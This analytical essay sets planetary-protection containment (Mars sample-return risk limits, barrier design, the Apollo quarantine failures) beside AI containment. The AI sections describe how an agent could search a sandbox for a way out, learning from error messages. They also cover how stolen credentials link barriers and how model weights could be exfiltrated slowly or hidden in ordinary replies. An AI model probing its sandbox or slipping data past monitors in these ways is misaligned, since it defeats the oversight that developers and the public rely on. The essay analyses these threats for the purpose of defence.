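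The larger change came from considering things that cannot reproduce alone. The smallest known virus measures 0.017 micrometres. Gene transfer agents, virus-like particles that carry pieces of DNA from one microbe to another, measure 0.03 to 0.08. The experts thought the risk from Martian versions of either was almost negligible, but they allowed for both and set three bands:

| Size of unsterilised particle | The ESF's position on a release |
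|---|---|
| Below 0.01 micrometres | Acceptable, because it is unlikely to contain any organism or virus |
| 0.01 to 0.05 micrometres | Potentially tolerable, if engineers can do no better at reasonable cost and independent experts agree |
| Above 0.05 micrometres | Never acceptable, because it might contain a free-living microbe |

The move from 0.2 to 0.01 micrometres reduced the permitted diameter by a factor of 20 and the volume by a factor of 8,000. Read literally, the word "never" in the last band requires a probability of zero, which no engineer can demonstrate. In practice, it stops designers from relaxing the size limit any further.

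The ESF review that Stoll presented in January 2026 kept both sizes and the 10⁻⁶ limit. It recommended treating the sizes less as the dimensions of an organism than as a stand-in for whatever might carry one, such as a grain of dust, because the carrier determines how the material moves through air and filters. It also called one in a million "a practical convention" and suggested new research on public attitudes, which may have shifted since the recent pandemics.

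### Where "one in a million" came from

The convention began in American food regulation. A 1973 notice in the US Federal Register treated a sufficiently small risk as "essentially zero", too low to need further regulation. The Food and Drug Administration then set that level at a lifetime risk of one in a million, apparently without consulting many experts, according to the European Science Foundation. Other regulators in the United States and abroad adopted the number but applied it to different risks. The American food rule uses it for the lifetime chance of developing cancer, while British guidance uses it for the chance of dying in a single year, which adds up to about 70 in a million over 70 years.

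Rummel chose this limit for Mars because the public and governments already widely accepted it, and because it was strict enough to reveal design and cost problems early. To check whether it was suitable, the ESF's experts looked at fields where regulators limit the probability of an event without knowing exactly what its consequences would be.

| Event | Limit | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
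| A living microbe remains on a sterilised medical item | 10⁻⁶ per item | Convention; the US Centers for Disease Control called it "strictly arbitrary" |
| A given system failure destroys an airliner | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | Accident records, divided among an assumed 100 types of failure |
| A new nuclear reactor releases a large amount of radioactivity | 10⁻⁶ per year of operation | International safety target, ten times stricter than for existing reactors |
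| An accident at a British nuclear site kills 100 or more people | 10⁻⁵ per year | Upper limit of what the regulator will tolerate; its goal is 10⁻⁷ |

The aviation figure has the best foundation, though it too rests partly on convention. Historically, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators therefore aimed for no more than one system-related accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed, arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure and gave each an equal share of that limit.

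These comparisons show that 10⁻⁶ is a reasonable figure, but not that the Mars limit is equally strict, because the units differ. A health service that uses 10 million sterilised items can expect about ten failures, while a space agency that flies one Mars mission can expect none, though nobody knows how bad a failure would be. The experts concluded only that the limit matched international practice for risks whose consequences are hard to estimate.

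### What the limit leaves out

The 10⁻⁶ limit applies only to the escape of an unsterilised particle, which would cause serious harm only if other events also occurred. According to the European Science Foundation, the sample or spacecraft must carry a living organism, and after the escape that organism must survive on Earth, replicate and spread far enough to meet a vulnerable species. It must then cause disease or push out native organisms.

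The table below shows a shortened version of the chain for two imaginary organisms. The values are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Each is the probability of a step given that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them is valid.

| Step | Hardy, harmful organism | Fragile organism |
|---|---|---|
| A living organism is in the sample | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| A particle carrying it escapes | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
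| It survives on Earth | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| It replicates | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| It spreads and causes serious harm | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| All five steps happen | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹³ |

Both missions exactly meet the limit, yet one is about 600,000 times as likely to cause serious harm. The limit does keep the total probability at or below 10⁻⁶ for particles of the regulated size within the 100 years, but risk also depends on severity, which the limit does not restrict. Regulators routinely accept a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but the same chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths.

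The experts therefore described the limit as a reduction factor applied to an unknown risk. They compared this with Ulysses, a solar probe launched in 1990 with plutonium on board. A safety panel calculated that an accidental release would raise a person's lifetime risk of cancer by at most 1.5 × 10⁻⁶. The chance of such an accident was below 10⁻⁵, so the overall added risk was at most about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The panel could calculate this risk because scientists know how plutonium affects people.

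Epidemiologists can estimate how a familiar germ would spread after escaping a laboratory. In one American model, a person who unknowingly carried the SARS virus out of a Boston laboratory had a 38% chance of infecting at least one other member of the public, and a 0.2% chance of starting an outbreak of 1,000 or more. The model needs an incubation period, a rate of transmission and a death rate, none of which is known for a Martian organism.

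### Testing the same limit on AI

An AI developer could similarly require that a model have at most a 10⁻⁶ chance of escaping its sandbox during a run. The risk would accumulate much faster, because a space agency might fly one sample-return mission in a decade, while a developer can start thousands of runs in an hour. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in n runs is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ.

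| Number of runs | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

To keep the total probability of release at one in a million over a million runs, a developer would need a limit of about 10⁻¹² per run. COSPAR's old budget is a better model for this than the per-mission limit. A developer could set a total probability for a year and divide it among its models and tests, so that heavier use would require stronger containment.

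The runs would not be independent, because they use the same model and often the same sandbox software. Harrison and North's argument therefore applies. In the extreme case, either the sandbox has a flaw that the model will always find or it does not, so a million runs are no more likely to produce an escape than one. This lowers the 63%, but it is only partly reassuring, because a flaw that let out one run would let out all the others.

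For several barriers around one system, dependence makes matters worse. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 1,000 runs and a network filter outside it also fails once in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both occur together once in a million runs. Now add a common-cause failure, a single event that defeats both barriers, such as the theft of a password that controls them. If this happens once in 10,000 runs, the total probability is:

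10⁻⁴ + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁴

That is about 100 times what the developer would get by multiplying the two failure rates. Making each barrier ten times more reliable would barely help, because the total probability would still be just above 10⁻⁴. The direction changes because ten heads in a row with the thumbtack correspond to all ten barriers failing, and such a run is far more likely when the tosses are linked.

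### When the contents look for a way out

All these calculations assume that a barrier has a fixed failure rate. This is reasonable for a sample capsule, because the micrometeoroids that could puncture it strike at random. But an AI agent trying to complete a task may test one route after another and learn from each failure.

If exactly one of a million possible commands opens a hole in the sandbox, an agent that picks commands at random has a 10⁻⁶ chance of finding it on each attempt and a 63% chance of finding it within a million attempts. An agent that never repeats a command is certain to find it within a million attempts. If error messages let the agent rule out half the remaining commands each time, it needs only about 20 attempts. The sandbox is the same in all three cases, so its failure rate depends on both the sandbox and the agent.

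Searching also links barriers that would otherwise be independent. An agent that gets through the sandbox may find a password or a network map that helps it get through the filter. Once the first barrier has failed, the chance that the second fails could therefore be much higher than one in 1,000. A better model can also make an old estimate worthless, even if the barriers haven't changed.

AI developers have one advantage over space agencies because they can test containment many times. If a barrier survives n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Demonstrating a failure rate below 10⁻⁶ would therefore take about 3 million trials, which is possible for software but impractical for a Mars capsule. But the result holds only for the model, tools and kinds of task in the trials. Engineers can reasonably estimate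 the chance that a server is wrongly configured, but any number for the chance that a future model finds a way out is closer to a guess.

### Proposals for numerical AI thresholds

Some researchers want developers to state how much risk they will accept, as nuclear regulators do. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung distinguished risk thresholds, which state how likely and how large a harm would be too much, from capability thresholds, which name an ability that makes a model too dangerous without further safeguards. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on capability thresholds to make decisions.

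Proposals in 2025 took a similar approach. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Siméon Campos and colleagues asked developers to set a risk tolerance, preferably in numbers, and translate it into measurable limits on a model's abilities and minimum standards for its safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published that July, calls for companies to define risk tiers by what their models can do. Companies may add probability estimates, but the code does not set an acceptable probability.

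In 2025, the physicist Max Tegmark and three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology urged companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a highly advanced AI. They named it after Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed him in 1959, Compton would have stopped the first bomb test if the chance of it destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Tegmark put the Compton constant at about 90%. The two figures are a poor guide to how the risks compare, because physicists could calculate how a nuclear reaction spreads, while Tegmark's estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how people would supervise machines that do not yet exist.

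Critics may object that such estimates give guesses a false precision. Harrison and North faced the same problem with Mars and replied that expert judgement is unavoidable, whatever data scientists have. Writing the judgement down as a probability at least lets other experts see and dispute it. But Harrison and North questioned whether even very sophisticated people can directly judge probabilities as small as 10⁻⁴. They recommended breaking the problem into contingencies that experts can judge more easily, which works only if the analyst also models how those contingencies depend on one another.

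The history of 10⁻⁶ suggests that a threshold can be useful despite the further objection that any choice would be arbitrary. Hospitals benefit from an arbitrary limit for sterile equipment because manufacturers can measure how well a sterilisation process kills microbes and improve it. An arbitrary limit is much less useful when nobody can measure whether a product meets it, as is currently the case with limits on AI catastrophe.

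Capability thresholds resemble the yes-or-no questions that replaced the Sagan–Coleman calculation. They avoid multiplying guesses, but they work poorly when the answer is uncertain, as it was after Anthropic's quick biology tests. For now, developers would do better to set numerical limits on particular failures they can test, such as a command reaching the internet from a sandbox. Each limit should specify the period, model and tools it covers, and should lapse when the period ends or the model or its tools change.

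## Designing barriers and planning for a breach

NASA and ESA had designed much of a system meant to return the Perseverance samples within the one-in-a-million limit before Congress withdrew its support in January 2026. Their design remains the best-documented plan for bringing Martian material to Earth.

### Sealing the samples

The innermost barrier is the tube in which Perseverance seals each core. NASA (2024) counted the tubes as extra protection and relied on three other elements: a primary container around the tubes, sterilisation of that container's exterior, and a secondary containment vessel. The system would tolerate the failure of any one of these three.

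Suppose that a release requires two of the three elements to fail, and that each fails independently with probability p. The chance of at least two failures is about 3p², so the system meets a limit of 10⁻⁶ if each element fails no more than about once in 1,700 missions. A single barrier could fail no more than once in a million missions to meet the same limit. However, the failures may not be independent, since a crash violent enough to crush one vessel could crush the other too.

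Robots would have done the packing in orbit around Mars. According to a NASA fact sheet (2022), once ESA's orbiter had caught the container, machinery on board would have passed it, sealed, into a clean chamber never exposed to Martian dust. There it would have gone into the secondary vessel and then into the entry capsule. NASA also planned to eject much of the packing machinery before the orbiter left Mars.

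NASA first considered brazing for the seal, which joins metal parts with a molten filler, but in May 2022 it revealed that it had switched to a shrink-fit, as the journalist Paul Marks reported. In a shrink-fit, one part expands when heated, slides over another and grips it on cooling. Nobody would be there to inspect the seal, so the European Science Foundation suggested backing up a proven seal with a leak sensor. If a seal fails once in 10,000 times, even a mediocre sensor that misses one leak in 100 would reduce the chance of an unnoticed leak to one in a million.

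Dust on the outside of the container needs separate treatment, because the container's seal does not contain it. In 2012 ESA and NASA had only one approved way to sterilise spacecraft, dry heat, which penetrates the whole object and could therefore alter the samples. Ultraviolet light and gas plasma (a gas of charged, reactive particles) work only on surfaces, which would be an advantage here, though it is hard to give every part of a complicated shape the right dose of ultraviolet. All these methods are based on the assumption that Martian life works roughly like life on Earth. The European Science Foundation warned that if Martian life used a solvent other than water, scientists might struggle both to detect it and to be sure they had killed it. A later NASA redesign of the lander's loading system would have kept dust from building up on the container.

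### Landing and transport

On the way home, a shield would have protected the capsule from micrometeoroids. About three days before arrival, the packing system would have released it towards Earth, according to NASA's Bruno Sarli. COSPAR's rules require a review before the mission commits to re-entry, so the decision to re-enter would have had to come before the release.

NASA gave the capsule a structure that would cushion its impact with the ground instead of a parachute, so that surviving the landing would not depend on a mechanism working at the last moment. The agency had reason to distrust parachutes, because those on its Genesis probe failed to open in 2004 and that probe's capsule broke apart in the Utah desert.

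NASA chose a military range in Utah for landing the Mars samples too. A recovery team would have put the capsule inside another container and flown it to a mobile laboratory nearby, according to JPL's *Mars Returned Sample Handling Architecture Overview*. The samples would then have gone by road or air to a permanent receiving laboratory. *NEPA*, NASA's summary of its environmental review, left the detailed study of that journey for later because the agency had not decided where the laboratory would be.

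Where a failure happens affects how far the material would spread. If the capsule broke up high in the atmosphere, it could scatter particles very thinly over a wide area. A hard impact or a laboratory leak would release them at a single point. The European Science Foundation thought the most likely cause of a release was human error or a deliberate act after the samples reached the laboratory, so it wanted people to handle the samples as little as possible. Much of the engineering effort, however, goes into the flight, the part engineers can model best.

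### A laboratory with two jobs

The receiving laboratory has to keep Martian material in and Earth material out, and these aims require opposite air pressures. Air flows from higher pressure to lower. A cleanroom for Moon rocks or computer chips is kept at a higher pressure than its surroundings, so air flows out through any gap and keeps dust out. A laboratory for dangerous pathogens is kept at a lower pressure, so air leaks inwards and the germs stay inside. Neither arrangement suits a Martian rock that might contain life, because it needs both kinds of protection.

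The Apollo planners had the same conflict. Their first concept, in February 1964, was a small vacuum chamber to protect the samples, with no provision for quarantine. By October 1965, quarantine had raised the projected cost of the laboratory from $6.5 million to $9.1 million, according to the National Academies' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*. Geologists wanted higher pressure inside to protect the rocks, but the planners chose the lower pressure that biologists wanted to protect the Earth.

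Modern designers can put one enclosure inside another. The NASA contractor Michael Calaway called this "containment inside of containment" when interviewed by Renner (2020), in *How scientists plan to protect Earth from extraterrestrial germs*. One possible arrangement is a cabinet with two walls and a filtered gap between them, which might use pressures like these:

| Space | Pressure relative to outdoors |
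|---|---|
| Laboratory room | −50 pascals |
| Inside the cabinet | −100 pascals |
| Gap between the cabinet's walls | −150 pascals |

A leak in the inner wall lets Martian dust into the gap between the walls, and a leak in the outer wall lets in room air. Filters catch the dust and any contaminants in the air. If both walls fail, air flows from the room into the cabinet, which contaminates the sample but tends to keep the dust in. Designers have to decide in advance whether keeping the sample clean or containing the dust matters more.

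China has chosen to attempt both in Hefei, though Xinhua did not describe how the laboratory's "two-way protection system" will work.

### Keeping the samples off Earth

Some scientists would avoid the problem by never bringing unsterilised samples to Earth. Sixteen professors spent ten weeks in the summer of 1978 at NASA's Ames Research Center designing a quarantine station for Earth orbit, as *Safeguarding Earth from Martians* (2017) recounts. They named it Antaeus, after the giant in Greek myth who drew strength from contact with the ground. *Orbiting Quarantine Facility. The Antaeus Report* (1981) describes its three barriers: sealed cabinets, the separation of the laboratory from the rest of the station, and space itself.

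A crew of five would have received one kilogram of Martian material and spent 60 days testing 100 grams, which the tests would have used up. They would have tried to culture microbes from the sample and exposed living cells from more than 100 Earth species to it. If they found no life, the other 900 grams would have gone down to Earth. If they found life, the work could have continued for six and a half years, with about 80 supply deliveries. If there was an accident, a Space Shuttle would have brought up a rocket to push the contaminated laboratory module into an orbit 8,000 kilometres high. The professors put the cost at between $1.66 billion and $2.2 billion, using 1970s estimates of Shuttle prices that proved far too low.

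The station would have orbited only 296 kilometres up, where it needed regular thrust to stay in orbit. If it had lost power, it would eventually have fallen to Earth with its contents. Cassie Conley, NASA's planetary protection officer from 2006 to 2018, told Marks that an orbiting facility would make sense only near a Lagrange point, where a spacecraft can hold its position with little fuel. If the laboratory failed there, it would drift away from both the Earth and the Moon. Conley also thought that instruments in microgravity were too unreliable for the work. SpaceWar added that a small station could run only fairly superficial tests, and listed the Antaeus report's own lead author, Donald DeVincenzi, among those who had pointed out problems with the idea.

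An opinion piece in Aerospace America proposed using the International Space Station instead. NASA had committed to running the station only until 2030, and at the time it expected the samples to arrive in 2033.

In the latest proposal, published in *Ambio* in May 2026, Frederick Moxley, a former Pentagon adviser, and Anthony Ricciardi, who studies invasive species at McGill University, call for a laboratory on the Moon. Its automated units would use robots to process every sample and would release nothing until tests had confirmed complete sterilisation, according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*. Moxley and Ricciardi argue that no laboratory on Earth can guarantee absolute containment, whereas the Moon is isolated and has no apparent biosphere to infect. In *Scientists call for a secure lunar quarantine facility for extraterrestrial samples*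 (David, 2026), Ricciardi also describes a "rebound" risk, in which a microbe from Earth could reach Mars on a spacecraft, evolve there and return as something new.

A laboratory on the Moon couldn't guarantee containment either, so the case for building one there depends on how much protection the distance would add. Distance would help a good deal if the Moon stayed isolated, but NASA and China both plan to build bases there. Conley considered contaminating the Moon nearly as bad as contaminating the Earth, and COSPAR's rules treat the two alike. Robots would remove many opportunities for human error, but engineers could also build a robotic laboratory in Utah and repair it when it broke. If only sterilised material left the Moon, the lunar robots would have to do all the work that needs an unaltered sample. The laboratory would also depend on a lunar base that nobody has built yet. NASA's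 past studies estimated that a permanent high-containment laboratory on Earth would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a mobile or modular one a fraction of that.

### Containment as a way to gain time

The officials who met in July 1964 assumed that if lunar organisms could infect the Earth, they would eventually do so despite any barriers. They intended quarantine to delay infection until scientists could develop a vaccine.

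According to Degroot's research, as quoted in CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms*, NASA planned for guards to seal the Houston laboratory at gunpoint after a serious breach. If that failed, workers would have buried the building and everyone in it under dirt and concrete. Degroot concluded that the quarantine had so many defects that it would have hastened a release.

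The burial plan also contradicted NASA's guidelines, which put human life above quarantine. Staff were to break quarantine for a major fire, or for a medical emergency that the laboratory could not treat. Carl Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal noticed that the second exception would have sent an astronaut with a severe lunar infection to a hospital, just when isolation mattered most. A breach plan has to settle such conflicts in advance, because people in an emergency will probably try to save the patient in front of them.

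If containment can only delay a release, people need to use that time to prepare for one. The European Science Foundation recommended planning for specific release scenarios, including releases that nobody notices at first. Local responders would need to watch for indicators chosen in advance, detect anomalies quickly, issue warnings and limit the damage. The experts expected a sudden, strange illness to attract attention quickly, but an organism that caused ordinary symptoms that developed slowly could spread widely before anyone recognised it.

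A release at a single point can spread widely. In 1952 someone released the myxoma virus on one estate in France, and within two years it had killed 90% of the country's wild rabbits. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens therefore rehearse for emergencies, and staff at one in Boston practise for spills, power cuts and cyberattacks, according to Renner.

### The same barriers around an AI model

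Most of these barriers have a counterpart in AI isolation. The matches in this table are loose analogies, not a scheme that either field uses.

| Mars return | AI counterpart | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed tube | Encrypted weights | The computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model |
| Second vessel that never touched Mars | Separate hardware with no network connection | Staff still have to bring in software and take out results |
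| Sterilised outer surface | Inspection of every file and drive that leaves | A file can hide data that inspectors do not know how to find |
| Few people handling the samples | Few staff with access, and two people to approve each use of the weights | Staff can misuse access remotely |

Air pressure also has a counterpart in the data diode, a device that passes data in only one direction. If it points inwards, the weights cannot leave through it, but an attacker can send in malicious software. If it points outwards, nobody can send commands in through it, but data can leak out. As in the Mars laboratory, the designer has to decide which failure is worse.

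Distance does little to contain an AI system, though it is the Moon's main attraction as a site for containing returned samples. A signal from a data centre crosses an ocean in a fraction of a second, so a remote site helps only if it has no outside connection. Operators may also be wrong about whether a site is connected. In 2026, some found that test environments they had thought closed were connected.

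AI developers concentrate on protecting model weights. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described more than 100 security controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. The standard is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not states that specifically target the company or sophisticated insiders who already have access to the weights. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outside connections unless staff had approved them.

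The usual scale for rating an AI developer's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should probably stop.

| RAND level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
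| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Like COSPAR's approach, this sets a standard for the container without predicting the harm from a failure. But RAND defines its levels by the opponent rather than by a probability. Google DeepMind adopted them in its 2025 safety framework, which recommended level 2 for some dangerous abilities and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach level 5.

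### How long a theft takes

A limit on outbound data is the clearest example of containment that works by delay. Copying a model out takes as long as its size divided by the rate at which data can leave. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (2,000 gigabytes) and only 10 gigabytes can leave each day, copying them out takes 200 days.

An AI model is easier to contain than a Martian sample in one respect, because a thief needs most of a very large file, whereas the escape of a single particle too small to see could release a Martian organism. If security staff stop the transfer halfway through, on day 100, the thief has half a model, which probably won't run properly.

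The delay is useful only to the extent that monitoring can detect the theft in that time. If security staff have an independent 2% chance of noticing the theft each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed for n days is 0.98ⁿ.

| Outbound limit | Days to copy 2 terabytes | Chance that nobody notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 200 | 2% |
| 40 gigabytes a day | 50 | 36% |
| 1,000 gigabytes a day | 2 | 96% |

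A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight with a quarter as many digits. This would cut the 200 days to 50, though it usually makes the model somewhat worse. The limit has to cover every exit, because a single large hard drive can hold several copies of the weights.

The limit must be high enough to allow ordinary use of the model. Ten gigabytes a day is enough for about 2.5 billion pieces of text of around four characters each. That is plenty for a test laboratory but too little for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. An attacker who controls the servers could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary replies. In 2025 Roy Rinberg and colleagues described a defence that recomputes a model's replies and looks for words the model would have been unlikely to choose. In their tests, it slowed this kind of theft more than 200-fold. None of these limits prevents harm when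 someone acts on a permitted answer.

### Recovering after a breach

Once a copy is outside, the delay no longer applies. A thief with a fast commercial connection of 10 gigabits a second could duplicate the same 2 terabytes in 27 minutes. Copies can run in many places at once, so stopping the model would require shutting down all of them.

A large AI model needs many specialised processors and a lot of electricity, so responders to an escape can try to cut off its hardware. Biologists may not have this option, because an organism that suits its new surroundings can multiply on whatever it finds there. Cutting off hardware works best when someone runs a stolen model on rented processors, because the cloud company can close the account. It hardly helps against a state with its own data centres.

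Work on emergency response has only recently begun to address AI that escapes human control. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Elika Somani and colleagues at RAND called for agreed warning signs, clear routes for alerting governments and plans for containment. Their advice closely resembles the European Science Foundation's on Mars. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, put more weight on prevention in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published the same year. It recommended restricting where people use a model and what tools and permissions it has, which would limit the potential damage in advance.

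The last resorts for stopping an escaped AI look no better than burying the Apollo laboratory. In another RAND paper from 2025, Michael Vermeer examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world and found none of them dependable. The options were shutting down the global internet, destroying electronics with nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and releasing other software to hunt the AI. The first two would cut off or wreck systems that people need to survive, and the third could create a second program that nobody controls.

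Rules for reporting breaches are more developed. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice agree to report serious security breaches, including theft of model weights, within five days. A California law in force since January 2026 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. But a theft of weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or injury. By then the thief may have had the model for months, using up the time that containment was supposed to provide.

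## Testing and running a quarantine: the Apollo record

Apollo is the only full trial of a restricted Earth return. NASA had to build, test and run a quarantine under a national deadline, and the surviving records show what went wrong at each step.

### Planning and construction

According to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Quarantine of Apollo Lunar Samples* (2002), NASA spent two years planning its laboratory for Moon rocks (including quarantine only in the second year), then one year building it and two years hiring and training staff. It was widely agreed afterwards that this was not enough time.

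According to Carter, George Mueller, who ran NASA's Office of Manned Space Flight, admitted to Congress in 1966 that the agency should have identified the need for the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in 1961 rather than 1964. Construction began in Houston that summer with money borrowed from other projects, because Congress had not yet approved the budget. Congress then provided $8.1 million, a million less than NASA had asked for. To save money, the builders reduced the floor area and installed one vacuum system instead of two in the room where staff would open the sample containers.

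The laboratory also had rival leaders. Its manager, Persa Bell, considered quarantine a waste of time and money, and he soon barely spoke to Walter Kemmerer, who was responsible for it. Bell wanted the best possible scientific instruments and had several rooms torn up just as they neared completion to install newer equipment.

### Choosing a microbe for the test

The laboratory's designers had the plague bacterium in mind, according to Degroot's research, as reported by CTV News. Plague is deadly, but how well a container works depends on how easily a microbe can get out and how long it survives outside. The plague bacterium does not form spores. It also infects people only under particular circumstances involving several animals, as Ward explains in *If Apollo Astronauts Had Brought Back a Moon Plague*.

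In early 1968 John Hodge, who later led an inspection of the laboratory, suggested testing it with the bacterium that causes Q fever. This microbe has a hardy, spore-like form and spreads easily through the air. Q fever rarely kills, but it can incapacitate people for days, and a leak could have sickened thousands of NASA employees shortly before the first landing. NASA's managers objected strongly. The Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, through which other government departments oversaw the quarantine, also advised against using such a hazardous microbe. NASA used harmless substitutes.

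The managers were right that deliberately risking an outbreak in Houston was a serious drawback of the test. But they objected because they thought the laboratory might leak, and Hodge wanted the test to find out whether it would.

### The rehearsals of 1968 and 1969

In October 1968 scientists spent ten days rehearsing the work and found 82 faults, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. Many involved the F-201, the vacuum chamber where staff would open the sample containers. Its designers wanted a vacuum to preserve any gases loosely held in the rocks and to keep the samples from reacting with air. Operators worked through gloves built into the chamber wall. With a vacuum on one side and ordinary air on the other, the gloves had to withstand a pressure of about 10 tonnes per square metre. They were so stiff that operators struggled to use small tools, and some of the gloves cracked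 and leaked. Operators also could not see some corners of the chamber.

Hodge's inspectors reported in December. Carter puts the number of deficiencies at 140, while NASA's history lists 72 mandatory changes and 91 desirable ones. Hodge called the management "generally sloppy" and recommended replacing Bell. The Houston centre's director kept Bell on for technical matters and put someone else in charge of administration.

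Further tests in early 1969 showed that the autoclaves kept filling with water. An autoclave sterilises objects with pressurised steam, and items leaving the containment area had to pass through one. Experts from the regulatory agencies visited in February and found too few technicians, incomplete training and inadequate procedures for the biological tests.

The most realistic rehearsal began in March and lasted about 30 days. According to Carter, every laboratory in the building broke containment at least once. If the laboratories had been handling real lunar material, the equipment failures would have exposed almost everyone working there to it. The F-201 broke down repeatedly, and its pumps contaminated the chamber with traces of organic matter. The amount varied, so scientists could not subtract it from their results.

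### Certifying the laboratory

These rehearsals revealed the faults while NASA still had a few months to correct them. On 7 April David Sencer, the interagency committee's chairman, told NASA that the regulators could not certify the laboratory without drastic changes, and listed 22 tasks. NASA put Richard Johnston, an engineer known for getting things done, in charge of the response.

According to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a team from the committee inspected the laboratory in late May, and the committee certified it on 5 June. Carter describes a weaker process, in which nobody went back to check that NASA had made the changes the inspectors requested. Instead, the people in charge of each test area certified that their own areas were ready, and the last of them signed less than 24 hours before Apollo 11 landed in the Pacific.

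Accounts of the final rehearsal in June also differ. NASA's history mentions only minor technical problems. According to the National Academies, the technical staff thought it had gone as badly as the March rehearsal, but a senior manager who had temporarily taken over the laboratory declared it a success. The staff's opinion deserves more weight because they had operated the equipment and the manager had a launch date to meet.

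### From the Moon to the ship

NASA had planned to lift the closed capsule onto a ship and connect it to a sealed quarantine unit. In October 1966 it discovered that no American aircraft carrier had a crane rated to lift the capsule in high seas with the crew inside, so the astronauts would have to climb out while the capsule floated in the ocean. NASA tried to compensate with precautions at each stage of the journey.

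| Stage | Precaution | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the Moon | The crew brushed and vacuumed off dust | Dust clung to suits and equipment |
| Flying home | Canisters that absorbed carbon dioxide also filtered the cabin air | The original analysis ignored loose dust in the cabin |
| Descending | None, because NASA considered a 14-kilogram filter too heavy | The capsule vented air about 3,000 metres up |
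| Floating at sea | Divers sprayed disinfectant around the hatch and vents | The crew opened the hatch to the outside air |
| Moving to the ship | The crew wore sealed suits with respirators | Salt water inside the suits suggested that they leaked |

The respirators were supposed to stop 99.98% of particles 0.3 micrometres across. At that rate, an astronaut who breathed out 5,000 such particles would still release one on average.

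The committee had also wanted a filter on the ventilation system that ran after splashdown. Deke Slayton, who was responsible for the astronauts, replied that the filter would make the cabin too hot and raise carbon dioxide to dangerous levels within 10 to 12 minutes. He also refused to have the crew hoisted aboard in the capsule, in case it fell.

Sencer warned NASA's administrator that if organisms escaped during recovery, the rest of the quarantine would be useless, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. He still accepted the plan for the first mission, as long as the crew followed strict cleaning procedures.

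Apollo 11 came down on 24 July 1969, and the committee was satisfied that the recovery had not broken containment. John Rummel, NASA's former planetary protection officer, later disagreed. The Deccan Herald quoted him as saying that if the capsule had carried organisms able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast". An organism that could live only in a human body would have been less likely to escape at sea, and the suits and the laboratory would have mattered more.

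### Breaches in Houston

The day after splashdown, a photo technician picked up a film magazine and found his hand covered with black dust. Buzz Aldrin had dropped the magazine on the Moon and left a note about it. CTV News reports that the technician and four other workers were exposed to the dust and later joined the astronauts in quarantine, but *Where No Man Has Gone Before* describes the technician as already in quarantine. He had to shower for five minutes to decontaminate himself.

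On 1 August a glove in the vacuum system ruptured, and two technicians went into quarantine. Four more people followed after an autoclave leaked on 5 August. Carter counts only these two breaks in containment and six workers, and concludes that the laboratory generally "functioned well". According to the Deccan Herald, Degroot found that 24 workers were exposed to lunar material and had to quarantine. The six workers and the five exposed to the film dust add up to only 11, so Degroot's total presumably includes incidents that the earlier histories left out.

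The laboratory had more trouble after Apollo 12. On 2 December, a cut glove in the vacuum chamber meant that 11 people had to go into the crew's quarters, which then held more people than they had room for. Some others who had been exposed fled before the guards arrived, according to the National Academies. NASA had made its technicians sign an agreement not to break out if ordered into quarantine, but the agreement could not stop them from leaving before the order came.

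### The verdict of 2002

When the National Research Council reviewed Apollo to prepare for Mars samples, it concluded that the quarantine "would have to be judged a failure". If the lunar material had contained lethal microbes, they would have infected the Earth in two places, the Pacific Ocean and Houston.

The council put much of the blame on time pressure. President Kennedy had promised a landing by the end of the 1960s, and the interagency committee accepted halfway measures rather than delay the landing. The deadline also affected plans for later missions. NASA headquarters wanted to launch one every two or three months, but the director of the Houston centre warned that the laboratory had enough professional staff to handle only one every four months, and only if each quarantine went well.

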